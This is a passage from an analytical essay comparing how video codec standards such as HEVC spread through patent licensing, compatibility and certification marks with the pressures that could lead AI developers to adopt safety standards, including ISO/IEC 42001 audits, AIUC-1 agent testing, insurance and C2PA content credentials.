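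### Court orders against PC makers

A patent pool's licence does not cover patents whose owners are outside the pool, as Acer and Asus, two large Taiwanese computer makers, found in 2026. Both appear on the VCL Advance pool's list of licensees, but Nokia is not on its list of patent owners, so a licence from that pool could not have settled Nokia's claims against them.

Klos (2026), in *Nokia vs Asus and Acer Regional Court Munich redefines FRAND rules*, reports that on January 22 the Munich Regional Court heard Nokia's case against Acer and Asus and ordered both companies to stop infringing a Nokia video patent. The patent covers a technique used in HEVC. Preiss (2026), in *Nokia wins German injunction against Acer and Asus in video patent dispute*, describes the order as part of a global dispute over licensing terms, with parallel proceedings in the European Union's Unified Patent Court,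 Britain and the United States.

Under the order, German shops could sell the Acer and Asus computers they had in stock but would receive no new ones for the time being, according to heise online's *Nokia patent lawsuit*. The two companies stopped selling certain products on their German websites. ip fray's *Nokia wins second pair of HEVC injunctions against Acer, ASUS in Munich* (2026) reports that Nokia then won another pair of orders over a second HEVC patent. That patent was due to expire in October 2026, but ip fray points out that a company is much less likely to get two orders lifted than one.

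The dispute ended on June 22, five months after the first order. *Einigung mit Nokia* (2026) reports that the companies settled with the help of a private arbitration tribunal and could sell their computers in Germany again. Gerke's *Patentstreit mit Nokia beendet* also reports the return to sale.

The orders penalised the sale of HEVC products without a licence from Nokia, however accurately the products decoded video. If anything, accuracy helps the patent owner, because every product that conforms to a standard infringes the patents essential to it. A maker who proves that a laptop conforms to HEVC has therefore proved much of the case for infringement.

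A maker facing such an order can pay for a licence or stop selling HEVC. Acer may have done some of both. DoNews' *宏碁华硕与诺基亚达成HEVC专利和解，德售设备恢复销售* (2026) reports that Acer will sell computers with and without HEVC installed, and that buyers of those without it can install it themselves. An AI model wrote the DoNews item, according to its disclaimer, so this detail needs confirmation from Acer. Leaving customers to enable a codec themselves is not a new idea. Under the AVC licence that DivX signed, a company that took reasonable steps to keep a codec disabled owed no royalty on it until the company gave the customer the means to switch it on.

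A laptop maker can probably leave out HEVC more easily than a television maker can. Laptop owners can often watch the same online video in another format, while a television that can't decode the local broadcasts is close to useless. In the compliance condition, b is therefore lower for laptops, so a smaller royalty or legal risk can outweigh it.

Courts have become important in these disputes because the standards bodies decline to say which terms are reasonable. German courts are willing to stop sales. Klos reports that, also in January 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a Munich order against the phone maker HMD. England's Court of Appeal has accepted arbitration as a way to settle worldwide licence terms when the patent owner asks for it, according to WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026).

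### How licensing can slow adoption

A royalty makes a standard more expensive to follow. If r is the royalty on each product, a maker who intends to pay it gains from adopting the standard only when c + r < b. In the earlier example, b rises with the share of video available in HEVC, and the maker adopted HEVC once that share passed 10%. A royalty of 2 raises the total cost to 3, so the maker now waits until the share passes 30%. If most makers reason this way, the share may take a long time to reach 30%, because video publishers are waiting for makers to adopt HEVC.

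Uncertainty has a similar effect. A maker who designs a product today may not know how many patent owners will ask for money over the next ten years, or how much. The common patent policy provides for reasonable terms but gives no figure to budget for.

In 2018 HEVC Advance stopped charging for HEVC content that reaches viewers by streaming, broadcast or other non-physical means. Next TV's *HEVC Advance Cuts Back on Some Royalty Rates, Caps* quotes the pool's chief executive as saying that the change would meet the needs of distributors who wanted to adopt HEVC. Pools rarely give up income without a reason, so the decision is decent evidence that the fees were putting some distributors off. It doesn't show how many, or how much sooner HEVC would have spread without the fees.

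Google, Netflix, Amazon and other technology companies also responded by forming the Alliance for Open Media, which released its own codec, AV1, in 2018. The alliance offers its members' essential patents royalty-free, but this promise binds only the companies that make it. In January 2025 Access Advance announced a patent pool for streaming services that covers AV1, HEVC, VP9 and VVC for a single charge, according to Streaming Media's *Access Advance Reveals Royalty Rates for Video Streaming Services*. A service that switches to AV1 to avoid royalties may therefore still be asked to pay them.

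That bill is still changing. Streaming Media's *Avanci Video Signs First Licensee and Publishes Rates* (2026) describes a rival streaming pool and explains that Access Advance charges reduced rates until it has signed up enough patent owners. Access Advance gives each owner a score, and licensees pay the full published rates when the scores add up to 75. In February 2026 the total was 60.5, so licensees paid 81% of those rates.

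Even so, companies have continued to take HEVC licences. Access Advance (2026) announced that 28 companies had joined HEVC Advance in the first half of the year. In January, its chief executive had said that every compliant licensee with an option to leave had renewed, and that lawsuits had led to licences. These figures come from the company selling the licences, and the deadline at the end of June gave companies a reason to sign before prices rose. They show that patent owners can collect royalties on a codec that is already in wide use, but not how many products would include HEVC if it were free.

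### Certification marks

A certification mark is a logo, protected by trademark law, that companies may put only on products that have met the owner's conditions, which can include passing a test. For example, the engineering association IEEE writes the radio standards behind Wi-Fi, and a separate trade group, the Wi-Fi Alliance, reserves its "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" logo for products that have passed its tests.

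Television offers a stricter scheme, which relies on electronic certificates inside the products as well as on paperwork. CI Plus is a standard for the slot in a television that takes a pay-TV module, a small card that unscrambles the channels a household has paid for. Film studios and broadcasters worry that a badly made television would let people copy those channels. CI Plus LLP's *CI Plus Device Interim License Agreement* (2025) therefore provides for testing as well as for licensing. Broadly, the scheme works as follows:

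1. A test partner tests the device and issues the results.
2. CI Plus LLP, the organisation that runs the scheme, registers the device type, which may cover many individual televisions.
3. Each television or module carries at least one digital certificate of its own, a small electronic file that other equipment can trace back to CI Plus LLP.
4. CI Plus LLP can later declare the registration void, and it can also reverse that decision.

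Because a registration can be withdrawn, makers have some reason to keep complying after the sale. Suppose that keeping a device secure costs the maker 3 per set, that buyers notice so little difference that b is only 1, and that losing the registration would cost 100 per set. If a maker who cuts corners has a 5% chance of losing it, the right-hand side of the condition is 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 6, and complying pays. Without the scheme it would be 1, and complying would not pay. A mark can therefore get makers to meet a requirement that customers hardly notice, which compatibility cannot do.

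Changes made to the product after the test can weaken the effect, as with the bicycle helmets, because somebody has to notice and report the change before the owner can withdraw the mark. The effect also depends on the maker wanting the mark. If shops and broadcasters will take products without it, the maker loses very little when it is withdrawn, and F is small.

A company that counterfeits the mark without ever joining the scheme has no registration to lose, so the mark's owner has to find the products and sue for trademark infringement, or ask customs officers to seize them at the border. Printing a logo on a box costs almost nothing, and shoppers can't tell a false logo from a real one by looking. A public list of certified products helps careful buyers, but few people check one before buying a cable.

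Digital certificates are harder to fake than printed logos. The issuer signs each certificate with a secret key, and other equipment can check the signature automatically, whereas a person has to check a printed logo. A forger without the key can't produce a valid new certificate and has to copy one from a genuine product. The issuer can then block the copied certificate. This works well when two devices have to communicate anyway, because one can reject the connection if the other's certificate fails the check.

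Test marks can hardly explain the spread of HEVC. The HEVC Advance logo comes with a licence and a discount, and the programme's published terms don't require the product to pass the conformance tests.

### A faulty decoder under each pressure

A television maker could pay every royalty and still sell a decoder that fails whenever a bitstream uses one unusual tool. The patent pool's accountant would compare the sales records with the payments and find nothing wrong, and a patent owner with a signed licence would have no reason to complain. If the maker stopped paying, both would act quickly, even if the maker had fixed the decoder in the meantime.

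Customers will complain only once broadcasters start to use the tool. The maker then loses sales because of the fault and has a strong reason to send out a software update. A test laboratory could find the fault before the first set is sold if its tests include the tool and the maker needs the laboratory's approval.

Patent licences therefore ensure that patent holders are paid, and can even lead a manufacturer to remove a working codec. Compatibility makes manufacturers conform without an inspector wherever a failure shows on the screen, which for a decoder is most of the time. A test mark can extend conformance to things buyers cannot see, but somebody has to run the test and be able to withdraw the mark. Manufacturers conformed to HEVC mostly because of compatibility, so the second premise of the argument from codecs holds mainly because buyers have no use for a bad decoder.

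## What AI safety standards require and what a certificate shows

The video codec standard HEVC specifies exactly what a decoder must output, but most AI safety standards let each company decide how its models should behave. They require the company to adopt a policy, assess its risks and keep records. A certificate can therefore be fairly good evidence about a company's procedures but little evidence about its models. This matters most for frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

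### What the existing standards govern

The documents that a developer might follow differ in what they apply to:

- Management-system standards cover how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and reviews risks. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023.
- Risk guidance describes how to find, assess and reduce the risks of AI. Examples are ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
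- Behaviour standards specify how to measure what an AI system does, and could also set the result it must achieve.

ISO/IEC 23894 helps organisations that develop, provide or use AI to manage risks, and covers consequences for individuals and society as well as for the organisation. The NIST framework, first published in 2023, divides similar work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's setting and the risks that arise there, "measure" covers assessing those risks, and "manage" covers deciding which to tackle first and how. The framework is voluntary and sets no level of safety that a model must reach.

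More detailed guidance exists for individual steps. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers the information an assessor should gather about a model, where people will use it, and its likely failures and misuse.

AI safety standards cover very little of how frontier models behave. For evaluation methods, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, published by the industry group AIQI Consortium, recommends two existing documents, ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring machine-learning performance and ISO/IEC 29119-11 on testing AI-based systems. It also mentions two drafts, numbered 23281 and 23282, on matters such as detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The consortium concedes that no widely adopted standard fully covers whether a model performs consistently after retraining. None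 of the documents it lists sets, for example, a maximum rate at which a chatbot may help someone plan a cyberattack.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

India's national standards body has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, as Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them, so a bank that uses a chatbot and the company that trained the model can both seek certificates. The requirements are in seven clauses:

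- Context (clause 4). The organisation works out its role, such as developer or user, and who has an interest in its AI. It then sets the scope of its management system. It must also decide whether climate change is relevant.
- Leadership (clause 5). Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility for carrying it out.
- Planning (clause 6). The organisation decides which risks are acceptable, assesses the risks it faces and chooses how to treat them. It also assesses what the intended use and foreseeable misuse of its AI could do to individuals and societies.
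- Support (clause 7). It provides money, competent staff and properly controlled documents.
- Operation (clause 8). It carries out its plans, and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes.
- Performance evaluation (clause 9). It monitors results and audits itself, and top management reviews the findings.
- Improvement (clause 10). When it fails to meet a requirement, it corrects the failure and considers whether it needs to remove the cause.

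An annex adds 38 controls, which are measures for keeping risks in check.

| Subject | Number of controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Write a policy for developing or using AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools and computers behind a system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess possible effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system and specify the criteria |
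| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for outsiders | 4 | Give people a way to report harm |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep to the system's intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities among the companies involved |

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls, and it may design its own. It decides which controls its risks require, then checks its choice against the annex for any necessary ones it missed. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and its reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. A law firm that buys a chatbot might leave out the control on preparing data, because it trains no models. A frontier developer would find that omission much harder to justify. Some companies let outsiders read their statements, and the German software company SAP publishes its own.

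The organisation also writes a scope statement that sets out what its management system covers. The AIQI Consortium says this can be a single department. It says even a new company that is not yet fully operational may qualify if it can show suitable procedures and policies. So a reader of a certificate first needs to know which part of the company it covers.

None of the controls specifies how a model must behave. The testing control requires the organisation to define its tests and the criteria for using them, and the accompanying guidance lets the organisation decide which error rates are acceptable. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* similarly tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

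Suppose two developers run the same test of how often a model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. Developer A's model helps in 1% of attempts and developer B's in 10%. If A has set its limit at 0.5% and B at 15%, A's model fails and B's passes, even though B's helps ten times as often. Both companies can conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The guidance advises A to reconsider or manage the shortfall, while B can go ahead. Good auditors would ask how B chose 15%, but they could not point to a lower figure in the standard.

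### From the first audit to recertification

India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certifiers using a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The form sets out, line by line, the general auditing rules from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additional rules for AI from ISO/IEC 42006.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client needs to withhold any relevant material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the management system properly without the material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. Otherwise the audit can go ahead. A frontier developer could therefore get a certificate without showing the auditors everything it has on a model.

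In stage 1 the auditors study the client's documents to understand the design of its management system and whether the client is ready for a full audit. The certifier reviews their report before deciding whether to continue.

In stage 2 the auditors check whether the client follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch people at work and read records. If the client's policy requires a senior manager to approve every release, for example, the auditors might pick some recent releases and ask to see the approvals. They look only at a sample, and at the closing meeting they must explain to the client that sampling leaves some uncertainty. The client agrees to the dates in advance and may object to particular auditors.

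Auditors record any failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. For a minor one, the client only needs an acceptable plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still depart from the standard in small ways. People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

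The certificate normally lasts three years. If the certifier decides to grant it on March 1, 2026, the first surveillance audit is due by March 1, 2027 and the second during 2028. The certifier must finish a recertification audit of the whole system before March 2029. Surveillance audits can be narrower, but they always cover earlier nonconformities, complaints and changes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate for four AI services in November 2024 and reports that it completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

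A frontier developer may release several models between the certifier's visits. The developer must promptly tell the certifier about major changes to its management system, but a new model released under the same procedures need not count as a major change. The certifier can also visit at short notice, for instance to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the developer persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, and it withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope if the developer does not fix the problem in time.

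### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds, and what accreditation bodies check

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management systems of every kind, including those for quality and the environment. On July 7, 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, with further requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. IEC (2025) describes the purpose as supporting the competence, consistency and reliability of these certifiers. Among other things, the new standard requires the following:

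- Each auditor must have worked full-time in computing or data protection for four years or more, and must have spent at least a year on work involving AI. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and some experience of auditing other management systems.
- The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning, impact assessment and all 38 controls. It must also be able to trace signs of a seriously harmful incident back to the part of the management system concerned.
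- The certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name.
- The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system.
- The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it, and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

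The ban on advice is meant to prevent conflicts of interest. For example, a certifier may not supply an external data protection officer to a company it certifies for AI management, though someone still has to detect violations. The rule on scope makes it harder for a company to certify only its safest department and leave out the processes that create the risk.

The requirements for experience are modest. An auditor with one year's work on AI can tell whether a developer ran a test, but may struggle to judge whether the test was a good one. Technical experts can help, under an auditor's direction. The leader of the audit team should normally have taken part in at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001. For up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits are enough instead.

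Accreditation bodies then check the certifiers. ISO (2025) names them as users of ISO/IEC 42006. ANAB, an American accreditation body, requires certifiers to meet that standard, along with ISO/IEC 42001 and a rule of its own (ANAB, *ISO/IEC 42001*). For part of this work, NABCB uses a form on which the certifier lists which of its own documents addresses each requirement, and an assessor marks yes or no for compliance and adds comments.

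The accreditation body assesses the certifier's procedures, the certifier audits the developer's procedures, and the developer tests the model. No one other than the developer has to test the model.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes Claude, announced on January 13, 2025 that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic (2025) says that Schellman Compliance, an ANAB-accredited certifier, issued the certificate. If the three-year cycle began around the time of the announcement, it ends around the start of 2028. The first audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so Schellman cannot have relied on the final version.

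The certificate covers Anthropic's AI management system, and the announcement doesn't name a particular model. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface that other companies use to build on Claude. The page refers readers to a separate article for consumer products, but that doesn't prove those products are outside the certificate's scope. Customers can check the exact scope in the certificate's scope statement, which Anthropic offers through its online Trust Center.

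Outsiders can check some of this without asking Anthropic. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* refers to a directory where people can look up the status of its clients' certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, also records the certification in its register, but not the scope (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025).

Anthropic describes the certification as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Such an audit can support most of that statement, but "comprehensive" is harder to justify because Anthropic chose the scope and the auditors worked from samples. Anthropic also lists as a key element of the framework rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended". Auditors can confirm that such testing is part of the company's procedures and look at examples, but the certificate does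 not show how any model performed.

| Claim | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic had a process for assessing AI risks | Yes, within the certificate's scope |
| Anthropic followed that process | Yes, as far as the auditors' sample showed |
| Anthropic tested a particular Claude model before releasing it | Only indirectly, because the auditors may have looked at other models |
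| That model refuses dangerous requests | No |
| That model is safer than one from a company without a certificate | No |

Certifiers attach similar limits to the certificates they issue. Sensiba's *Certificate of Registration* (2026), for the company ShareVault, says the certificate must "in no way imply" that ShareVault's products, processes or services are certified. EY CertifyPoint (2026) goes further in Google's ISO 9001 certificate for quality management, disclaiming "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

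A certificate for a management system can easily sound like one for a product, as when Google Cloud tells customers that its cloud platform, its Workspace software and the Gemini app "are certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant". The standard has no test for products, so the certifier can only have found that the management system covering them conforms. The products in scope may contain other companies' models. A-LIGN (2025) certified the management system of the software company Automation Anywhere, and the scope includes models that the company accesses through Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud services. That certificate concerns how Automation Anywhere manages the models, not how their developers trained them.

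### Can a conforming company release a dangerous model?

A certified company can still release a dangerous model in at least three ways. It may set a lax limit, as developer B did. It may set a strict limit but use a test that misses the dangerous behaviour. Or it may find the danger, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and release the model anyway, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve the remaining risk but does not cap it. Similarly, an encoder that turns every film into a grey rectangle can still conform to HEVC. Viewers would notice the rectangle at once, but a dangerous ability in a model may go unnoticed until somebody misuses it.

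There is still a reasonable case for process standards. Suppose a chatbot gives advice that injures a patient. If its developer followed ISO/IEC 42001, an investigator should be able to find the risk assessment, the manager who accepted the remaining risk and the record of earlier complaints. Without such records, the company can more plausibly claim that nobody knew of the danger or was responsible for preventing it. Staff may also report the danger before anyone gets hurt, because the standard's guidance on reporting concerns recommends anonymity or confidentiality and protection from reprisals.

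Process standards also stay useful longer than fixed tests. A test from 2023 would not cover abilities that models acquired later. A requirement to reassess risks after significant changes does apply to those abilities, though it helps only if the developer looks for them.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the developer has achieved its objectives. But the developer chooses those objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to be measurable only "if practicable". If a developer aims for no serious misuse of its model and then has several cases, the auditors should find that it missed its objective. A developer whose sole objective was to train all its staff in AI ethics could report complete success after the same incidents.

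The objection is therefore right about what a certificate proves about a model, but the records still have some value, as the defence claims. Their value depends largely on who can see them. The certifier gives its audit report to the client and must keep what it learns confidential unless the client consents to disclosure or the law requires it. A customer may see only the certificate and perhaps the statement of applicability, while a court or regulator that can demand the underlying records could find out which risks the company knew about and who accepted them.

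## Whether the pressures behind codec standards also act on AI developers

A chatbot with poor safeguards works with other companies' software just as well as a safe one, so the need for compatibility, which did most to spread HEVC, doesn't push AI developers to adopt safety standards. The third premise of the argument from codecs therefore depends on other pressures. Suppliers, customers, insurers and the owners of certification marks could all make it expensive to ignore a safety standard, and some have started to.

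### Compatibility and harm to strangers

The compliance condition for television makers applies to AI developers too. Complying pays when c < b + pF, where c is the cost of complying, b the developer's own gain from it, p the chance of getting caught if it doesn't comply and F the penalty. Suppose a safeguard against helping hackers costs a developer 1 per customer and adds only 0.2 to its earnings, because few customers choose a chatbot for that reason. Complying then pays only if pF exceeds 0.8. The penalty must therefore exceed 16 per customer if the chance of getting caught is 1 in 20, or 1.6 if it is 1 in 2.

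The gain is small because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the safeguard prevents damage worth 10 per customer, nearly all of it to hospitals and businesses that hackers would have attacked. For society, installing it would be well worth the cost, but the hospitals aren't the developer's customers, so they can't switch to a competitor. By contrast, the person who sees the broken picture on a faulty television is usually the one who paid for it.

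Some failures do hurt the customer. If a shop's AI system invents a refund policy or deletes records, the shop will complain and may cancel its contract. For safeguards against such errors, b might be 3, and the developer would install them even with no inspector. The condition therefore predicts that developers will work harder on reliability than on preventing misuse, even if one standard covers both.

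A developer may also fear a scandal or care about the victims. Both motives raise b, but they vary from company to company.

### Patents on safety techniques

Television makers can't avoid HEVC's essential patents, but an AI developer can leave out a patented safety technique and still sell a chatbot. That developer doesn't infringe the patent, so the patent's owner has no reason to sue it and can demand money only from developers that use the technique.

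Patents could even discourage compliance. A royalty of 0.1 on the safeguard against hacking raises its cost from 1 to 1.1, so pF has to exceed 0.9 instead of 0.8 for a developer to comply.

### Suppliers of chips, computing power and models

Developers do need some things that other companies control, above all advanced chips and the data centres that contain them. Suppose that losing its computing power would cost a developer 100 per customer. A 1% chance of losing it for ignoring the standard would make pF equal to 1, which is enough to make the developer comply.

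Some suppliers already attach conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits certain uses, cloud companies forbid illegal activity on their computers, and Google expects apps in its store that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. These terms mostly govern what people do with a product, and they don't require the company that trained the model to conform to a safety standard.

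Stronger conditions are mainly proposals. Under one, cloud companies would rent very large amounts of computing power only to developers that could show they followed certain safety practices. Under another, chips would contain a mechanism that reports their location or disables them unless their licence is renewed. Governments restrict exports of the best chips, but these controls mainly concern who gets the chips and where.

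Suppliers also have less reason than patent owners to enforce such terms. A patent owner gets paid for enforcing its rights, while a cloud company that cuts off a large developer loses the income, perhaps to a rival. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, so cutting it off would also damage their own investments.

### AIUC-1, a test mark for AI agents

One scheme for business customers combines a certification mark with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as answering customers or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup with $15 million in initial funding, launched the standard in 2025. AIUC's founder, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars.

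ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, while AIUC-1 also includes tests of a particular agent. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls in AIUC-1. Of the controls, 65 are mandatory, and whether the rest apply depends on what the agent does. The standard covers data and privacy, security, harmful output, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the AIUC-1 certificate and uses it in its marketing.

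Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the agent and the vendor's policies with the standard and looks for gaps.
2. The vendor closes the gaps with AIUC's help.
3. AIUC attacks the working agent. It might try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or obey malicious instructions hidden in a document.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the agent conforms.

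The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. If an update breaks a safeguard the day after a test, the fault could go unnoticed for about three months, compared with up to a year between routine audits under ISO/IEC 42001. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Limebear doesn't report how many they failed, so the total tells us more about how much testing was done than about how safe the agents are.

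The scheme's main weakness is that AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The security specialist Zeltser points this out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and compares it with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if the agents they certified and insured caused losses. That is a good answer for a wrongly issued refund, which leads to a claim, but a weaker one for a cyberattack whose victims never learn that an agent was involved, because no claim then reaches the insurer.

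AIUC-1 also lets vendors choose their own auditors and, because it doesn't define "AI agent", decide which of their systems to submit. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on harmful output and harm to society. Customers have the least reason to complain in these areas, so AIUC-1 may be least demanding where other pressures are already weak.

Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, was the first auditor AIUC approved. BSI advertises a similar service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public register, where buyers can look it up.

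Companies that sell agents are the natural customers for AIUC-1. The financial software company BlackLine, for example, announced its certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Such companies often build on a model that somebody else trained. The standard requires them to investigate their suppliers, so some pressure may reach frontier developers indirectly. But the obligation falls on the vendor, and a small vendor can hardly insist on seeing a frontier developer's internal test results.

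### What buyers put in their contracts

Business customers can make a voluntary scheme binding on their vendors by writing it into their contracts. A procurement clause might require a vendor to hold a certificate, report incidents promptly or let the buyer run its own tests, and a vendor that refuses loses the contract.

SOC 2 is a good precedent. In a SOC 2 examination, accountants assess how well a company such as a cloud provider protects its customers' data. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that many companies seek a SOC 2 report because their business partners' contracts require one. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, created SOC 2 and publishes the journal.

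On October 19, 2026, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC had introduced a joint offering. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), whose firm sells both services, says in *Schellman CEO* that it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and includes the quarterly tests of agents. The pairing could help AIUC-1 spread, since purchasing departments already know SOC 2 and may find it easier to add a test to a familiar request than to make a new one.

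The history of SOC 2 also suggests a risk that buyers who accept any certificate will reward vendors for choosing lenient auditors. Suppose a vendor earns 20 a year, of which 2 comes from customers that insist on a certificate. If making its agent conform costs 1, complying leaves the vendor 1 better off than having no certificate. But if a lenient auditor will issue the certificate for 0.3 without the vendor improving anything, using that auditor leaves the vendor 1.7 better off.

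Accountants say something like this has happened with SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy reports that software companies promise results within weeks or even hours, and one accountant describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. A cheap report may still satisfy the contract, though careful buyers reject it. These accountants compete with the cheap providers and have an interest in higher prices. The journal gives no figure for how many reports are poor.

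It is also unclear how often contracts require AIUC-1. Schellman says large buyers increasingly consider AI governance when evaluating vendors, but it sells the audits and gives no numbers. Limebear suggests only that software vendors may find AIUC-1 in buyers' questionnaires.

### What insurers exclude and what they reward

Insurers could charge less to companies that conform to a safety standard, or refuse to cover those that don't. So far they have mostly moved to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. LaPorte (2026) reports in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that by July, state regulators had approved more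 than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain one. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the number might not be known until policies came up for renewal, although a specialist it interviewed expected rapid adoption. The law firm Fenwick warns that narrower definitions in cyber, professional and directors' policies may also reduce cover less visibly.

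Exclusions affect the compliance condition. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of facing a claim for 50, and a safeguard would halve that chance. Its expected annual claims are 1 without the safeguard and 0.5 with it.

| Insurance | Company's yearly cost without the safeguard | Company's yearly cost with it | Gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers AI, same premium of 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
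| Excludes AI | 1 in expected claims | 0.5 in expected claims | 0.5 |
| Covers AI, premium matches the risk | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An exclusion can thus encourage safety as much as a discount does, because it leaves the company to bear its own losses. With these figures, the gain for the developer in the earlier example would rise from 0.2 to 0.7. The safeguard costs 1, so other penalties would still have to add more than 0.3 to make it worthwhile.

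Neither approach works unless the victims can make the company pay. A company also can't lose more than it owns. If it has assets of 100, a disaster costing 5,000 is no worse for its owners than one costing 100, so even an uninsured company has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

Exclusions and discounts affect a standard differently. A company whose policy excludes AI may reduce its risk however it likes, or stop using AI for risky work. Insurance that is available only with a certificate rewards companies for getting the certificate. AIUC's insurance works this way, and Limebear writes that certification made insurance available for the agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. He doesn't mention a premium or a limit on claims, so outsiders can't tell how much the certificate is worth to those customers.

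### Content credentials, the closest match to a codec

AI standards designed to let one company's software read another's output can spread for much the same reason as HEVC. The best example is Content Credentials, a format for recording where a file came from, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes. According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), its backers include news organisations, social media platforms and companies that make AI tools.

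A content credential can state, for example, that a particular AI tool generated a picture. C2PA's *FAQs* and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describe the main steps:

1. The camera or AI tool writes a record of how and when it made the file.
2. It calculates hashes of the file and the record, the same kind of short code that helps engineers to test HEVC decoders.
3. It signs the result with a secret key and attaches a digital certificate from an approved authority.
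4. Another company's software, called a validator, recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and traces the certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

A record that only its maker's software could read would be nearly useless, so each company has a reason to follow the common format. Testers can check conformance directly by giving a validator intact and altered files and seeing whether it tells them apart. C2PA charges no licence fee, so companies avoid the royalties that made HEVC more expensive to adopt, though the authorities that issue certificates may charge for them.

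The trust list adds a penalty for products that C2PA hasn't approved. Anyone may build software that uses the format, but a product needs C2PA's approval to receive a signing certificate. Without a certificate, it can still write records, but validators that follow the rules won't treat them as trusted. Pay-TV modules have a similar scheme, in which other equipment can reject a device whose certificate fails the check.

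C2PA started its conformance programme in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation, including an account of how the product protects its secret keys. Staff ask follow-up questions, and accepted products go on a public list. The programme has two levels of assurance, and the certificate records which one applies. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, which compares the programme with Wi-Fi certification.

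C2PA's programme was at first less strict than the comparison suggests. According to Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a record of a talk about the programme, applicants would initially declare their own compliance, because auditing was complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. The programme therefore began largely as first-party assessment, with C2PA's staff reviewing the paperwork.

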